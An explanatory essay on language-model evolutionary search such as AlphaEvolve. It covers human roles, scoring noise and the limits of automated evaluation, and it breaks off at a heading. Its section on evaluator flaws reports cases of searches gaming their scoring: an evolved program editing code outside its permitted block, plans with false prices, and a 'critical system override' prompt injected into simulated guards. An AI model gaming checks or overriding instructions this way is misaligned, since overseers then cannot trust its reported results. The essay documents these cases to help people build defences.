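| Cap set of 512 points | The evaluator and a greedy skeleton | The function that ranks the vectors |
| Cap set capacity above 2.2202 | The same, plus a restriction to symmetric sets | An early symmetric set, then much larger ones |
| Kissing arrangement of 593 balls | The problem and a score that penalizes overlaps | The search programs and the arrangement |
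| 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications | The tensor formulation, a standard optimizer and the rounding rule | A much better optimizer, and the method it found |
| Matrix exponent below 2.371177 | The theory, a new optimizer and the exact proof | A better optimizer, with about 40% of the gain |
| Google's job-placement rule | The old rule, a simulator and the later tests | The new formula |
| Google's chip circuit | An optimized circuit, the goals and the correctness checks | The removal of unneeded bits |

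People also chose the problems. Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries were on open problems suggested by Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised Novikov and colleagues on how to present them to the system. This is a substantial contribution because a suitable problem needs a score that can improve in small steps and a record that can still be improved.

The work on cap set capacity is the best documented collaboration between people and the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved their first successful program further to make it easier to understand, using a slightly different score that subtracted a millionth of a point for each high-priority vector the skeleton had to leave out. The new program was longer, but its symmetry was easier to see. About four fifths of the total gain in the lower bound came after people had read the code and restricted the search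 to symmetric sets.

The search still deserves credit for the symmetry. Fewer than 1% of full-size sets of that kind have it, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. FunSearch could not detect that the symmetry was useful for larger problems, and the researchers might never have looked for it without the program.

Human work also made the 512-point cap set easier to understand. The program added vectors in order of priority, so the first 128 in its list were exactly those without a zero. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed this, which led them to their explicit description of the set.

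### Were the discoveries autonomous?

In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, a person defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". This roughly describes what happens during a run. Nobody picks the candidates or suggests the next edit, and a run can go through thousands of programs. For the 4×4 matrix method, the researchers didn't even add their own ideas to the starting program.

But people usually decide part of the "how" as well, because they choose what to evolve and may fix most of the code in advance. They can also stop a disappointing run, change the prompt or the score, and start again. Researchers rarely report how many times they did this, so a result may have needed more human guidance than the final run suggests.

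The searches that found the 48-multiplication method and the 512-point cap set seem autonomous in the same sense as a chess program, which chooses its moves without help after people set the rules and the goal. The capacity bound and the new matrix exponent are better described as joint work, since people took some of the decisive steps between searches.

None of these systems chose its own question or judged whether the answer was important. Even AgentDiscover's agent, which plans its own search, gets the problem and the evaluator from people.

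## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

If an evaluator gives high scores to some bad candidates, an evolutionary search will probably find them, and the record it reports may be false. An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator, without solving the problem. Researchers have found exploits in mathematics, scheduling and the code that runs language models. They usually noticed because a score was implausibly good, or because somebody reran or read the winning program.

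The problem is older than language models. In 2020, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of accounts of it from earlier work on artificial evolution. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 accounts from across machine learning and write that the field's methods often give you "what you asked for but not what you wanted".

### Why a search finds the flaws

Evaluator errors accumulate when they raise scores. If the evaluator scores a bad candidate too high, the search keeps it, puts it in later prompts, and gets more like it. The search loses a good candidate that is scored too low, but then carries on.

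The language model doesn't have to look for a flaw, because with enough attempts an accident will do. Suppose one program in 10,000 happens to trigger one. Ten attempts would hit it about 0.1% of the time, 10,000 attempts about 63% of the time, and a million attempts almost always. The exploit may then beat every honest candidate, since real improvements have a limit that false ones can exceed. (Random noise in a measurement can also put a mediocre candidate on top, even if the evaluator has no flaw.)

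### A packing record that does not exist

This evaluator is for packing discs into a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. It has a tolerance of 0.001, which somebody might add so that valid packings don't fail because of rounding errors.

```python
from itertools import combinations
from math import hypot

def evaluate(discs, tol=0.001):          # each disc is (x, y, r)
    for x, y, r in discs:
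        if r <= 0 or min(x, y, 1 - x, 1 - y) < r:
            return None                  # sticks out of the square
    for (x1, y1, r1), (x2, y2, r2) in combinations(discs, 2):
        if hypot(x1 - x2, y1 - y2) < r1 + r2 - tol:
            return None                  # overlap
    return sum(r for x, y, r in discs)
```

The best possible score for two discs is 2 − √2, or about 0.5858. Let s be the sum of the radii. Each centre is at least its own radius away from every side, so the centres differ by at most 1 − s both horizontally and vertically. They are therefore at most √2(1 − s) apart. Discs that don't overlap have centres at least s apart, so s ≤ √2(1 − s), which gives s ≤ 2 − √2.

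The evaluator only requires the centres to be at least s − 0.001 apart. A search can therefore reach 0.5862 by putting the discs in opposite corners and letting them overlap by 0.001. It would report this as a small improvement on the bound, although no valid arrangement can beat it.

The error grows with the number of discs. If the evaluator for the 26-circle problem has the same tolerance at the walls, adding 0.0005 to every radius in a valid packing creates overlaps of at most 0.001. The packing still passes, and its score rises by 26 × 0.0005 = 0.013. AlphaEvolve's real improvement on this problem, from 2.634 to 2.635, was less than a tenth of that increase.

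One fix is to subtract 0.0005 from each radius before adding up the radii. The smaller discs fit without overlapping, so the score may be slightly too low but never meaningfully too high.

The evaluator also has a worse flaw. In Python, any check of whether the special value NaN ("not a number") is less than something is false. A disc with radius 1,000 and an x-coordinate of NaN passes both tests and scores 1,000, because the tests reject a disc only when a comparison shows that it doesn't fit. To fix this, the tests should require a comparison showing that the disc fits before they accept it.

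### Rounding in the mathematics study

Georgiev and colleagues had to guard against rounding errors in several of their 67 problems. One problem was to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. A search could exploit numerical inaccuracies by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the researchers required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100.

A few of the AlphaEvolve results still need an exact check. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere that gives the same average as the whole sphere for every polynomial up to a certain degree. The evaluator computed an error that is zero for an exact design, and accepted anything below 10^−8. For degrees 19 and 21, AlphaEvolve found sets that met this threshold with fewer points than any design in the literature. The researchers call these sets high-precision candidates and leave the proof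 that exact designs lie nearby to future work.

### Tests on too few cases

In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals from it numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

The function sin²(100πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.01, so an evaluator that samples only those points would estimate its average as zero, when the true average is one half. If the score divides by the estimated average, it can become enormous. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which worked on their other problems of this type.

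Another flawed evaluator scored attempts to find the smallest share of all possible triangles a network can have, given its share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a smaller area under them.

However, the true curve bulges upward between some of the points. A very large network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, and one with two thirds of the links can have as few as 22.2% of all possible triangles. A straight line between those two points passes through 13.3% at a link share of 60%, but the true minimum there is about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve chose networks so that the straight lines between their points cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score beat the proved optimum.

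The researchers noticed the mistake because they already knew the right answer. They replaced the straight lines with limits that provably hold between the points, and the search then converged to the correct curve. If the problem had been open, they might have mistaken the first result for a discovery.

Tests on real programs can have the same weakness. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that rewrote the code around an AI programmer to make its work more secure. The score on the 30 tasks used in the search rose from 46.7 to 100, with every program working and every attack blocked, but the security did not carry over to other tasks. In runs with another search method, the evolved code often hard-coded the search tasks' pattern of crashes. The evaluator ran the programs and the attacks, so its measurements were accurate, but they covered too few cases.

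### Scores that leave something out

The October 2026 comparison of evolutionary search with independent sampling included a task to schedule 300 database transactions. Oved and colleagues found that the highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them. The evaluator measured throughput but didn't check that the schedule was complete.

This exploit changed the ranking of the harnesses. The table shows each harness's score divided by that of independent sampling at equal token cost. The audit gave credit only to programs that scheduled all 300 transactions.

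| Harness | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |

EvoX went from last place to first, although the remaining differences are tiny. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all versions of the exploit, so much of the search had gone into variations of a useless program.

A language model can also be a poor stand-in for a person. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that identify a hidden function, partly by putting simple questions to a language model that had access to it. Testing one program took hundreds of questions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. When asked whether the function was periodic, this model sometimes began its answer by stating the function. The best programs got it to do so as quickly as possible. Restricting the answers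 to "yes" and "no" stopped the model from revealing the function this way, but many of the answers were still wrong.

In a related experiment, cheap models played three guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee the prize if the guards answered correctly, but the guards often made mistakes, so this solution averaged only $83. The search then tried rewording the questions. Next, its language model proposed giving the guards false instructions, writing that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning question, which announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, earned $110 every time. The evaluator therefore scored a correct solution too low and gave a perfect score to one that bypassed the puzzle.

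### Code that interferes with its own scoring

Some evaluators use information that the candidate supplies. In the task of sending data cheaply between clouds, the evaluator calculated the cost of a plan from prices in the plan itself, and a few programs produced plans with prices far below the real ones. Running these programs again gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues caught them by comparing the network in each plan with the original. One was the best program found with EvoX, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

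A candidate can also change code that was supposed to stay fixed. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for ways to shrink a language model's KV cache, the memory where it keeps intermediate results for the text it has read. The evolved function was meant to rank the entries, and fixed code would then keep the best 17%. After 1,264 rounds, the model appeared to perform as well as with the full cache. In simplified form, the search had made this change:

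```python
keep = np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # before: the k best entries
keep = np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # after: every entry
```

The supposedly shrunken cache performed like the full one because it was still full size. The language model had changed a line that the researchers had put outside the block it was allowed to edit. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers around the block, and its patching code didn't enforce them. The researchers discovered the change by reading the program. By then the search had discarded a valid program from round 1,073, which they reported as the result instead.

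Simulators can have similar gaps. In Google and Berkeley's search for processor cache policies, one candidate won because of a flaw in the simulator, ChampSim. Researchers had used ChampSim for years, but they generally wanted accurate results and had little reason to look for flaws to exploit.

In the best-known early case, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025, an evolutionary system that rewrote code for graphics processors, and reported very large speed-ups. Outside programmers tested the code and found that some of it didn't work as reported. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in its test code had let some candidates avoid the correctness check. Such a flaw can arise when a test computes the right answer first and leaves it in memory. A candidate can then run very fast by returning that answer as its own output without computing anything.

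### How often does this happen?

Oved and colleagues counted how many runs ended with an exploit as their best program. These figures are for searches with GPT-5 mini.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 |
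| Serving language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Even a low rate of exploits matters when people report the best of many runs. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, as in the first row, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 40 runs does. An exploit that scored five times as high as a legitimate solution would then be reported as the best result.

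The rate also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning transaction programs was an exploit, though three of the cloud plans had false prices. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, cites a benchmark outside evolutionary search on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, 13.9%. The survey warns against pooling such figures, since they depend on the task and the set-up. These few tasks don't establish a general rate for evolutionary search either, but the two rates of zero are encouraging, and both came from evaluators that check the candidate's output themselves.

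### Defences and what they miss

This table is a rough judgement of how well each defence deals with the errors described above.

| Defence | Rounding | Too few cases | Incomplete score | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or interval arithmetic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Held-out tests | No | Mostly | No | Rarely |
| Random comparison with trusted code | Partly | Mostly | Often | Partly |
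| Limits on what code may change | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Reading the winner | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Proof assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |

An evaluator can avoid rounding by using exact arithmetic with fractions. It can also use interval arithmetic, which gives each number a proved lower and upper limit, and accept a packing only if the discs fit for every value within those limits. Both methods are slower than ordinary arithmetic. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared what they call a "leaky" evaluator, which was fast but used rounded numbers, with a slower one that used fractions.

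A common compromise is to search with a fast, approximate evaluator and check only the best candidate exactly, as Dupont and colleagues did for the matrix multiplication exponent. The search may then use its whole budget on candidates that fail the exact check.

Requiring exact checks can also narrow the search. An evaluator using rounded numbers can't determine whether a point lies exactly on a line, so for one problem about points and lines the team allowed only whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes. That restriction rules out some arrangements.

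For the three-dimensional moving sofa problem, the researchers accepted a lower score that they could prove. They divided the sofa into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This proves a volume of at least 1.81, although they estimate the true volume at 1.84.

Held-out tests expose a program that has memorized its 30 search tasks, but not a flaw in the scoring rule, because a schedule with three transactions would score just as well on 300 new tasks. They also require extra data and computing time, and they become less useful when reused repeatedly.

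An evaluator can compare a candidate's results with those of a trusted program on random inputs, as the evaluator did for FlashAttention. This requires a trusted program that does the whole job, and usually a small tolerance for numerical differences, because two correct programs can round differently. The comparison can easily miss rare failures. If a candidate is wrong on one input in a million, testing 1,000 random inputs has a 0.1% chance of revealing the error.

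*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* proposes that OpenEvolve reject any patch that changes code outside the marked block, which would take about ten lines of code. It also proposes telling the language model about this rule and checking how many entries the candidate keeps. AgentDiscover goes further by keeping the evaluator on a separate server. Neither arrangement would have caught the false cloud prices, because the programs were allowed to supply them.

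A person can often tell by reading a program that it does nothing useful, but reading takes time, and many evolved search programs are hard to follow. A quick first step is to compare the score with any known limit, which exposed the triangle error. People also tend to read only the final winner, and by then the exploit may have spread through the population.

Software can check candidates earlier. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads every candidate that passes the evaluator. If the agent judges a candidate to be an exploit, the system doesn't use it as a parent. This adds an agent session for each passing candidate, and the agent can be wrong. For transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues limited the checking by rerunning a program only if it would beat the best one that had already passed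 their audit. This took about six reruns per search instead of 200. They point out that recording how much of the task each program completed would have made even these reruns unnecessary.

A proof assistant such as Lean rules out rounding errors and untested cases because it checks a proof that covers every case. But the proof must first be written in a formal language, which was too hard for AlphaProof in the case of the four-dimensional Kakeya sets.

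Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone states the 26-disc problem as "find a list of 26 discs inside the square such that no two different discs overlap". A list that repeats one disc of radius 0.5 twenty-six times meets this condition, because it contains no two different discs. The radii add up to 13, about five times the record, and Lean would accept the proof. The author should have written that discs at different positions in the list must not overlap. A person has to catch this error by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

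## Why did cheap, fast and trustworthy scoring give the clearest discoveries?

Cheap, fast scoring lets a search try many candidates, and trustworthy scoring means the best-scoring candidate is usually good. Trust seems to matter more than speed. In the simple model below, ten exact tests find as good a candidate as a million very noisy ones. A score that rises with partial progress also helps. But part of the contrast with other fields comes from which problems people chose and how easily outsiders can confirm the answers. The proofs of 2026 also show that a strong model can sometimes work without a score until the end.

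### How many candidates a search can test

With a one-second test, 1,000 machines can score about 86 million candidates a day. With a five-hour test, like the one Dupont and colleagues used for the matrix multiplication exponent, they can score 4,800 a day. If a test takes a month on a laboratory bench, 100 benches can score 100 candidates a month.

The table shows how long three amounts of testing would take, ignoring the time the language model takes to write the candidates. FunSearch used about a million samples for its main results, and 5,000 stands for the "thousands" that AlphaEvolve needs.

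| Test | 1,000,000 candidates | 5,000 candidates | 15 edits, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second, 1,000 machines | 17 minutes | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Five hours, 1,000 machines | 7 months | 1 day | 3 days |
| One month, 100 benches | 833 years | 4 years | 15 months |

The last column shows why a test's speed is separate from its cost. Extra machines can run more tests at once, but they can't shorten a chain of edits in which each edit builds on the result of the previous one. AlphaEvolve's optimizer for small matrices came from a chain of 15 edits. Novikov and colleagues warn that slow tests limit how many edits a search can make in succession, unless several machines can share the work of a single test.

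Faster tests stop helping once machines can test programs faster than the language model writes them. The FunSearch run that would take two days on Google Cloud produced about a million programs a day, so machines able to test 86 million a day would mostly sit idle. AlphaEvolve uses this spare capacity by evolving search programs, each of which can try millions of objects by itself.

Better models also reduce the number of tests needed. ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing. If each test took a month, 100 benches could test 150 candidates in two months, but there would be time for only two rounds of edits.

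### What noise does to the winner

Suppose that the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator adds random noise, which is also normal and has a standard deviation of s. The search draws N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the true value of this winner is

M(N) / √(1 + s²),

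where M(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from the bell curve.

Noise raises the standard deviation of the scores to √(1 + s²), so the winning score averages M(N) × √(1 + s²). Only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores comes from true differences between candidates, so on average only that fraction of the winning score reflects the winner's true quality. Multiplying the average winning score by this fraction gives the formula.

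| Candidates tested | Exact scoring | Noise equal to the spread of true values | Noise three times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

With exact scoring, the best of 100 candidates lies about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the scores contain noise with three times the spread of the true values, the top scorer among a million candidates has a true value only about 1.5 standard deviations above average, no better than the best of ten with exact scoring. Its measured score would average about 15 standard deviations above the mean, and nine tenths of that would be noise.

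If the noise is different each time, repeating the tests helps a lot. A search could test 10,000 candidates 100 times each and average the results, instead of testing a million candidates once. This would cut the noise to a tenth and raise the winner's true value from 1.5 to 3.7. But repetition doesn't reduce an error that is the same every time, such as one caused by a simulator that leaves out an important effect.

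*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of drug discovery, makes this distinction between a test's reliability and its predictive validity. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. Its predictive validity is how well it ranks candidates by the outcome that matters, measured as a correlation. In the model above, this correlation is 1/√(1 + s²), or about 0.32 when the noise is three times the spread.

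Their own model filters many candidates to find a few rare good ones. In it, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates tested. The best-of-N model gives a similar result. If the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a search that tested 1,000 candidates would have to test about 23,000 to do as well.

Chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year during the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of screening them later fell tenfold. Yet the cost of developing each new drug, after inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the tests became worse at predicting what works in patients. Other things also changed over those 60 years, but their calculation shows that a small decline in the tests' validity could have been enough to explain the rise.

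A construction avoids this problem because the evaluator directly measures what people want to know. For a cap set, that is its size, so s is zero if the code is correct.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes bell curves, independent draws, and noise that has nothing to do with the candidate. Real searches break all three assumptions.

Candidates in an evolutionary search descend from parents that scored well, so the draws are not independent. SMCEvolve, for example, gives a program more copies the higher it scores. This can make the search much more powerful than the formula suggests. Suppose a search tests 100 variants of a program, keeps the best as the next parent, and repeats this for ten rounds in total. If the variants always spread evenly around their parent, the search gains 25 standard deviations with exact scoring, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 independent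 draws. If the scoring noise is three times the spread of the variants, the gain is only 8.

That example greatly overstates the benefit of evolution, because most edits to a good program make it worse. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, evolution usually beat independent sampling by only a few percent. But noise in the scores would still reduce the gain from each round, and later rounds can also go wrong by building on a bad program that got a lucky score.

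There is often a limit to how good a candidate can really be, but a flaw in the evaluator can give a few candidates enormous false scores. Testing more candidates can then make the top-scoring one worse, because the search is more likely to find one of those few.

Smith saw this happen without any evolution. A language model wrote 114 programs independently of one another to find patterns in DNA, and Smith scored each on 15 synthetic datasets and 53 real ones. For most programs, the two scores rose together. But the program with the highest synthetic score did badly on real data, so picking the top synthetic scorer from a larger group gave worse real-data results on average. A second set, written from a different prompt, had no such program, and there picking from larger groups gave better results. The decline therefore depended on a single bad program, but a single program can mislead any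 search that always keeps the top scorer.

A milder version of this problem appears on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which agents chose their final program by its score on data they could see. Choosing the program that did best on the hidden test would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain probably comes from luck on the hidden test, so more accurate scoring during the search would not capture all of it.

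### Why partial credit helps

A test can be fast and exact and still give a search very little guidance. There are about a million possible sets of numbers from 1 to 20, since each number is either included or left out. Suppose only one set is right and the evaluator returns only "pass" or "fail". A failure doesn't show how close the guess was, so a search would need about 524,000 guesses on average.

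Now suppose the evaluator returns the number of correct decisions out of 20. The search can change one decision at a time and keep the change if the number goes up, so it needs at most 21 tests. No real evaluator gives this much information, because it would have to contain the answer already. A search guided by real graded scores can also get stuck, as swapping numbers one at a time does at the greedy set of eight, but the scores at least show which failures came closer.

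Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch works best when a problem has an efficient evaluator, a part of the program that the search can evolve separately, and a graded score. One of their examples is MAX-SAT, where the aim is to meet as many as possible of a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A candidate that meets 95 out of 100 conditions scores higher than one that meets 90.

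There is often more than one way to score a problem. For the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between them. This made the search faster and more successful than counting the pairs that touch, which would treat a gap of 0.001 and a gap of 5 as equally bad. More generally, they found that AlphaEvolve excels when the score changes smoothly enough for the search to improve it step by step, and that it sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

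Software testers use a similar method for problems where success is rare. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of altered inputs, most of which reveal no bugs. Modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input reaches and build on inputs that reach new code. He and colleagues argue that automated research needs a similar signal that takes few resources to measure, tracks real progress and is hard to game. They admit that nobody has yet shown which signal would work. Even in fuzzing, the tool that reaches the most code doesn't always find the most bugs.

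More detailed feedback does not always help. Smith compared agents that saw results for each dataset with agents that saw only an overall score. For agents given no rules about scientific method, the detailed results raised the average best score from 0.82 to 0.86. For agents given the full set of rules, the detailed results lowered it from 0.84 to 0.80. Each version had just ten runs, so luck could explain much of both differences.

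### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned these ideas into a general claim. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and the two are "proportional". Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- people agree on what a good solution is
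- a test takes only seconds
- many tests can run at once
- the result closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the score can rank solutions, and doesn't just pass or fail them

Wei calls AlphaEvolve perhaps the greatest public example of the law, though the law is strictly about training models and AlphaEvolve searches with an already trained model. One of Wei's examples is fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This task has all five properties, since a smaller outer hexagon is clearly better and a computer can quickly check whether anything overlaps.

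Wei also explains why overfitting, a serious problem in most of machine learning, is harmless here. A program that recognizes faces has to work on faces it has never seen, but a program that finds a packing of 11 hexagons only has to solve that one problem, so it doesn't matter if it is useless for 12. This reasoning applies to constructions, but not to results such as the job-placement rule in Google's data centres, which has to work on future jobs.

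Tasks can also become easier to verify. With a good set of test cases, for example, a computer can check a program that a person would take hours to read. Averaging many pass-or-fail tests gives a graded score, such as 83 out of 100. But averaging works less well for a single open question, such as whether a theorem is true, because there is only one case to test.

The law works better as a rule of thumb, because verifiability has no unit and "proportional" can't be meant literally. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also points out that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, which leaves few cases for comparison.

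The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. A failure is hard to count as evidence against the law, because there may be no better solution to find. But good scoring is not enough, since AlphaEvolve had an exact, fast and graded score on one problem about sums and differences and still fell well short of a classical construction.

Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, call the need for an automated score a limitation, since it rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* (2025), the mathematician Simon Frieder expected AlphaEvolve to apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks. Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on artificial scientists, was more optimistic, and thought it could work in any area of science that has concrete metrics or simulations.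 If the noise argument is right, simulations are less promising than concrete metrics, because a simulation can be wrong in the same way every time.

### Other explanations

Mathematical discoveries may only look clearer because anyone can confirm them. Google's job-placement rule is probably worth far more money than an arrangement of 593 balls, but outsiders can check only the arrangement, not Google's claim that the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity. This is partly true almost by definition, since a "clear" discovery is one that people can verify, but it doesn't show that good scoring makes a search find more.

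A better test is to keep the method the same and change the score. In the cylinder problem, which allows this comparison, the graded score gave better results. Magellan, Google's compiler project, offers a similar but less exact comparison. Its search soon beat LLVM's hand-written rule on program size, where measurements barely vary, but struggled to beat LLVM on speed, where measurements were noisier and slower. Both cases suggest that the score affects what the search finds as well as how sure people are of the result. But LLVM's engineers may also have worked harder on speed than on size, leaving less room for improvement.

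Another possibility is that few people had worked on these problems, which explains some of the results well. It fits with how quickly other researchers broke several of AlphaEvolve's records, and with Georgiev and colleagues' own view that its finds were already within reach.

Neglect of the problems doesn't explain all of the discoveries. AlphaEvolve got below 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, which the specialized AlphaTensor had failed to do. The lower bound on the growth of cap sets had also improved only slightly in 20 years, despite work by several mathematicians. Cheap scoring can also lead to discoveries on neglected problems, because when setting up a problem takes hours and testing it costs a few dollars, it makes sense to try problems that nobody thought were worth months of work.

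Novikov and colleagues also chose to concentrate on mathematics, computer science and computer systems because problems there usually allow automatic scoring. They didn't test the same method on slow laboratory experiments, so the lack of discoveries in such fields is weak evidence that it can't work there. The comparison has to rest mostly on the few cases, like Magellan, where people did try a harder score.

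### Does the checking have to happen during the search?

The proofs of 2026 are the strongest challenge to the idea that a search needs good scoring throughout. FunSearch left out theorem proving because an unfinished proof is hard to grade. General reasoning models have since proved hard theorems, apparently without any graded score for them. These include OpenAI's proofs that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4 (October) and no lower than 9/4 (November).

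A simple calculation suggests how this is possible. Suppose an answer takes 15 correct steps, and a weak model gets each step right 1% of the time. If a test catches mistakes after every step, the model needs about 100 tries per step, or 1,500 in total. If the only test comes at the end, one attempt in 10^30 succeeds.

Stronger models depend less on scores along the way. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time needs about 19 tries with a test after every step. With a test only at the end, 3.5% of its attempts succeed, so it needs about 28 complete attempts, or roughly 430 steps, which is wasteful but feasible.

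The stronger model may still owe its ability to earlier training on problems whose answers were easy to check. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems whose solutions a computer can check directly from collections of related problems with known answers, such as those from mathematics competitions. Developers can train a model on the known answers and then give it a problem that has none. The essay also notes that an agent can create its own checks as it works, for example by testing part of a solution. OpenAI has published too little about its model to show how much such training or checks contributed to the 9/4 proofs.

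Evolutionary search itself provides similar evidence. Independent sampling uses the score only once, to pick the best program after the model has written them all. Yet it came close to evolution in most of Oved and colleagues' comparisons. But the weaker models of 2023 never found the full set without evolution on FunSearch's admissible set problem.

He and colleagues propose using a signal that takes little compute to guide the search, and a separate, protected test, which the search can't query repeatedly, to decide what counts as a discovery. They predict that this would reduce false discoveries, but have not yet shown it across real research problems. For many constructions, one exact evaluator can do both jobs, which is a large part of why those problems are convenient.

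If the cheap signal is only a guide, it can be wrong fairly often without producing a false discovery, although its errors may waste much of the budget. The final test has to be trustworthy, but it can be slow if there are few candidates. In the example, 100 benches could run all 28 attempts in one month. That would require a model that proposes experiments as reliably as the example's model performs its steps, and the proofs of 2026 don't show that any model can.

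## Which technologies can be scored automatically, and which need slow physical tests?

A computer can fully score an algorithm, a compiler or a delivery route. It can usually score only a model of a power grid, a molecule or a fusion plasma. Drugs, batteries, materials, aircraft and chip factories must eventually pass physical tests, which take from days to more than ten years. Evolutionary code search will therefore probably improve algorithms much faster than physical products, although it can also speed up the software engineers use to design those products.

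What matters most about a test is its cost, how long the result takes, how well the score agrees with reality, and how many tests can run at once. A technology can do well on one of these and badly on another. A laboratory can test dozens of battery cells side by side, but each one takes days. A laboratory with one fusion reactor has to run its experiments one after another, though each lasts only seconds.

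*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the times in the table for matrix multiplication, computer networks, light-trapping chips and batteries. The car figure comes from Mohamed Elrefaie and colleagues at MIT, who in 2024 used about 3 million processor-hours to simulate the airflow around 8,000 car designs. Google DeepMind reported the fusion times in 2022, when it described its experiments on a Swiss reactor. The trade group BIO calculated the average time for drugs, and Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated the median cost of the trials behind US approvals in 2015 and 2016. The last two rows are single cases, Boeing's 787 and TSMC's first factory in Arizona.

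| Technology | Wait for one test | Cost of one test | What a good score can miss | Tests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication method | 0.7 milliseconds | Almost nothing | Nothing, if the code is right | One per processor |
| Route with 1,000 stops | About 1,000 additions | Almost nothing | Traffic, errors in the map | One per processor |
| Traffic rules for a computer network | 11 to 27 hours | A computer for that time | Traffic that the simulation leaves out | One per computer |
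| Light-trapping chip | About 10 hours | 160 processor-hours | Manufacturing defects | One per 16 processors |
| Car body | About 4 hours on 100 processors | 375 processor-hours | Turbulence that the simulation simplifies | Limited by computers |
| Control of a fusion plasma | Up to 3 seconds, then 15 minutes to reset | Time on a shared reactor | How a larger reactor behaves | One per reactor |
| Battery charging method | About 4 days for 100 charges | One cell and a test channel | Ageing after the 100th charge | 48 in one laboratory |
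| Power-plant steel | Up to 100,000 hours (11 years) | A furnace and test rig | Faults in welds | One per rig |
| New drug | 10.5 years from first trial to approval | $19 million for one late trial | Rare or late side effects | Limited by patients and money |
| New airliner | 20 months of flight tests | Six aircraft | Rare failures, decades of wear | A few aircraft |
| New chip factory | About 3.5 years to build and start | Billions of dollars | Later faults and changes in demand | Very few |

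Most physical products go through several of these kinds of test. Chemists may rank a drug by computer, then try it on cells, on animals and finally on people. The early tests are fast, but they are poor predictors of how the drug will do in people. BIO found that drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had only a 7.9% chance of approval, although all of them had looked promising in earlier tests. By Scannell and Bosley's argument, a search that ranks more candidates with the same poor tests may gain very little.

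### Where a computer can do all the scoring

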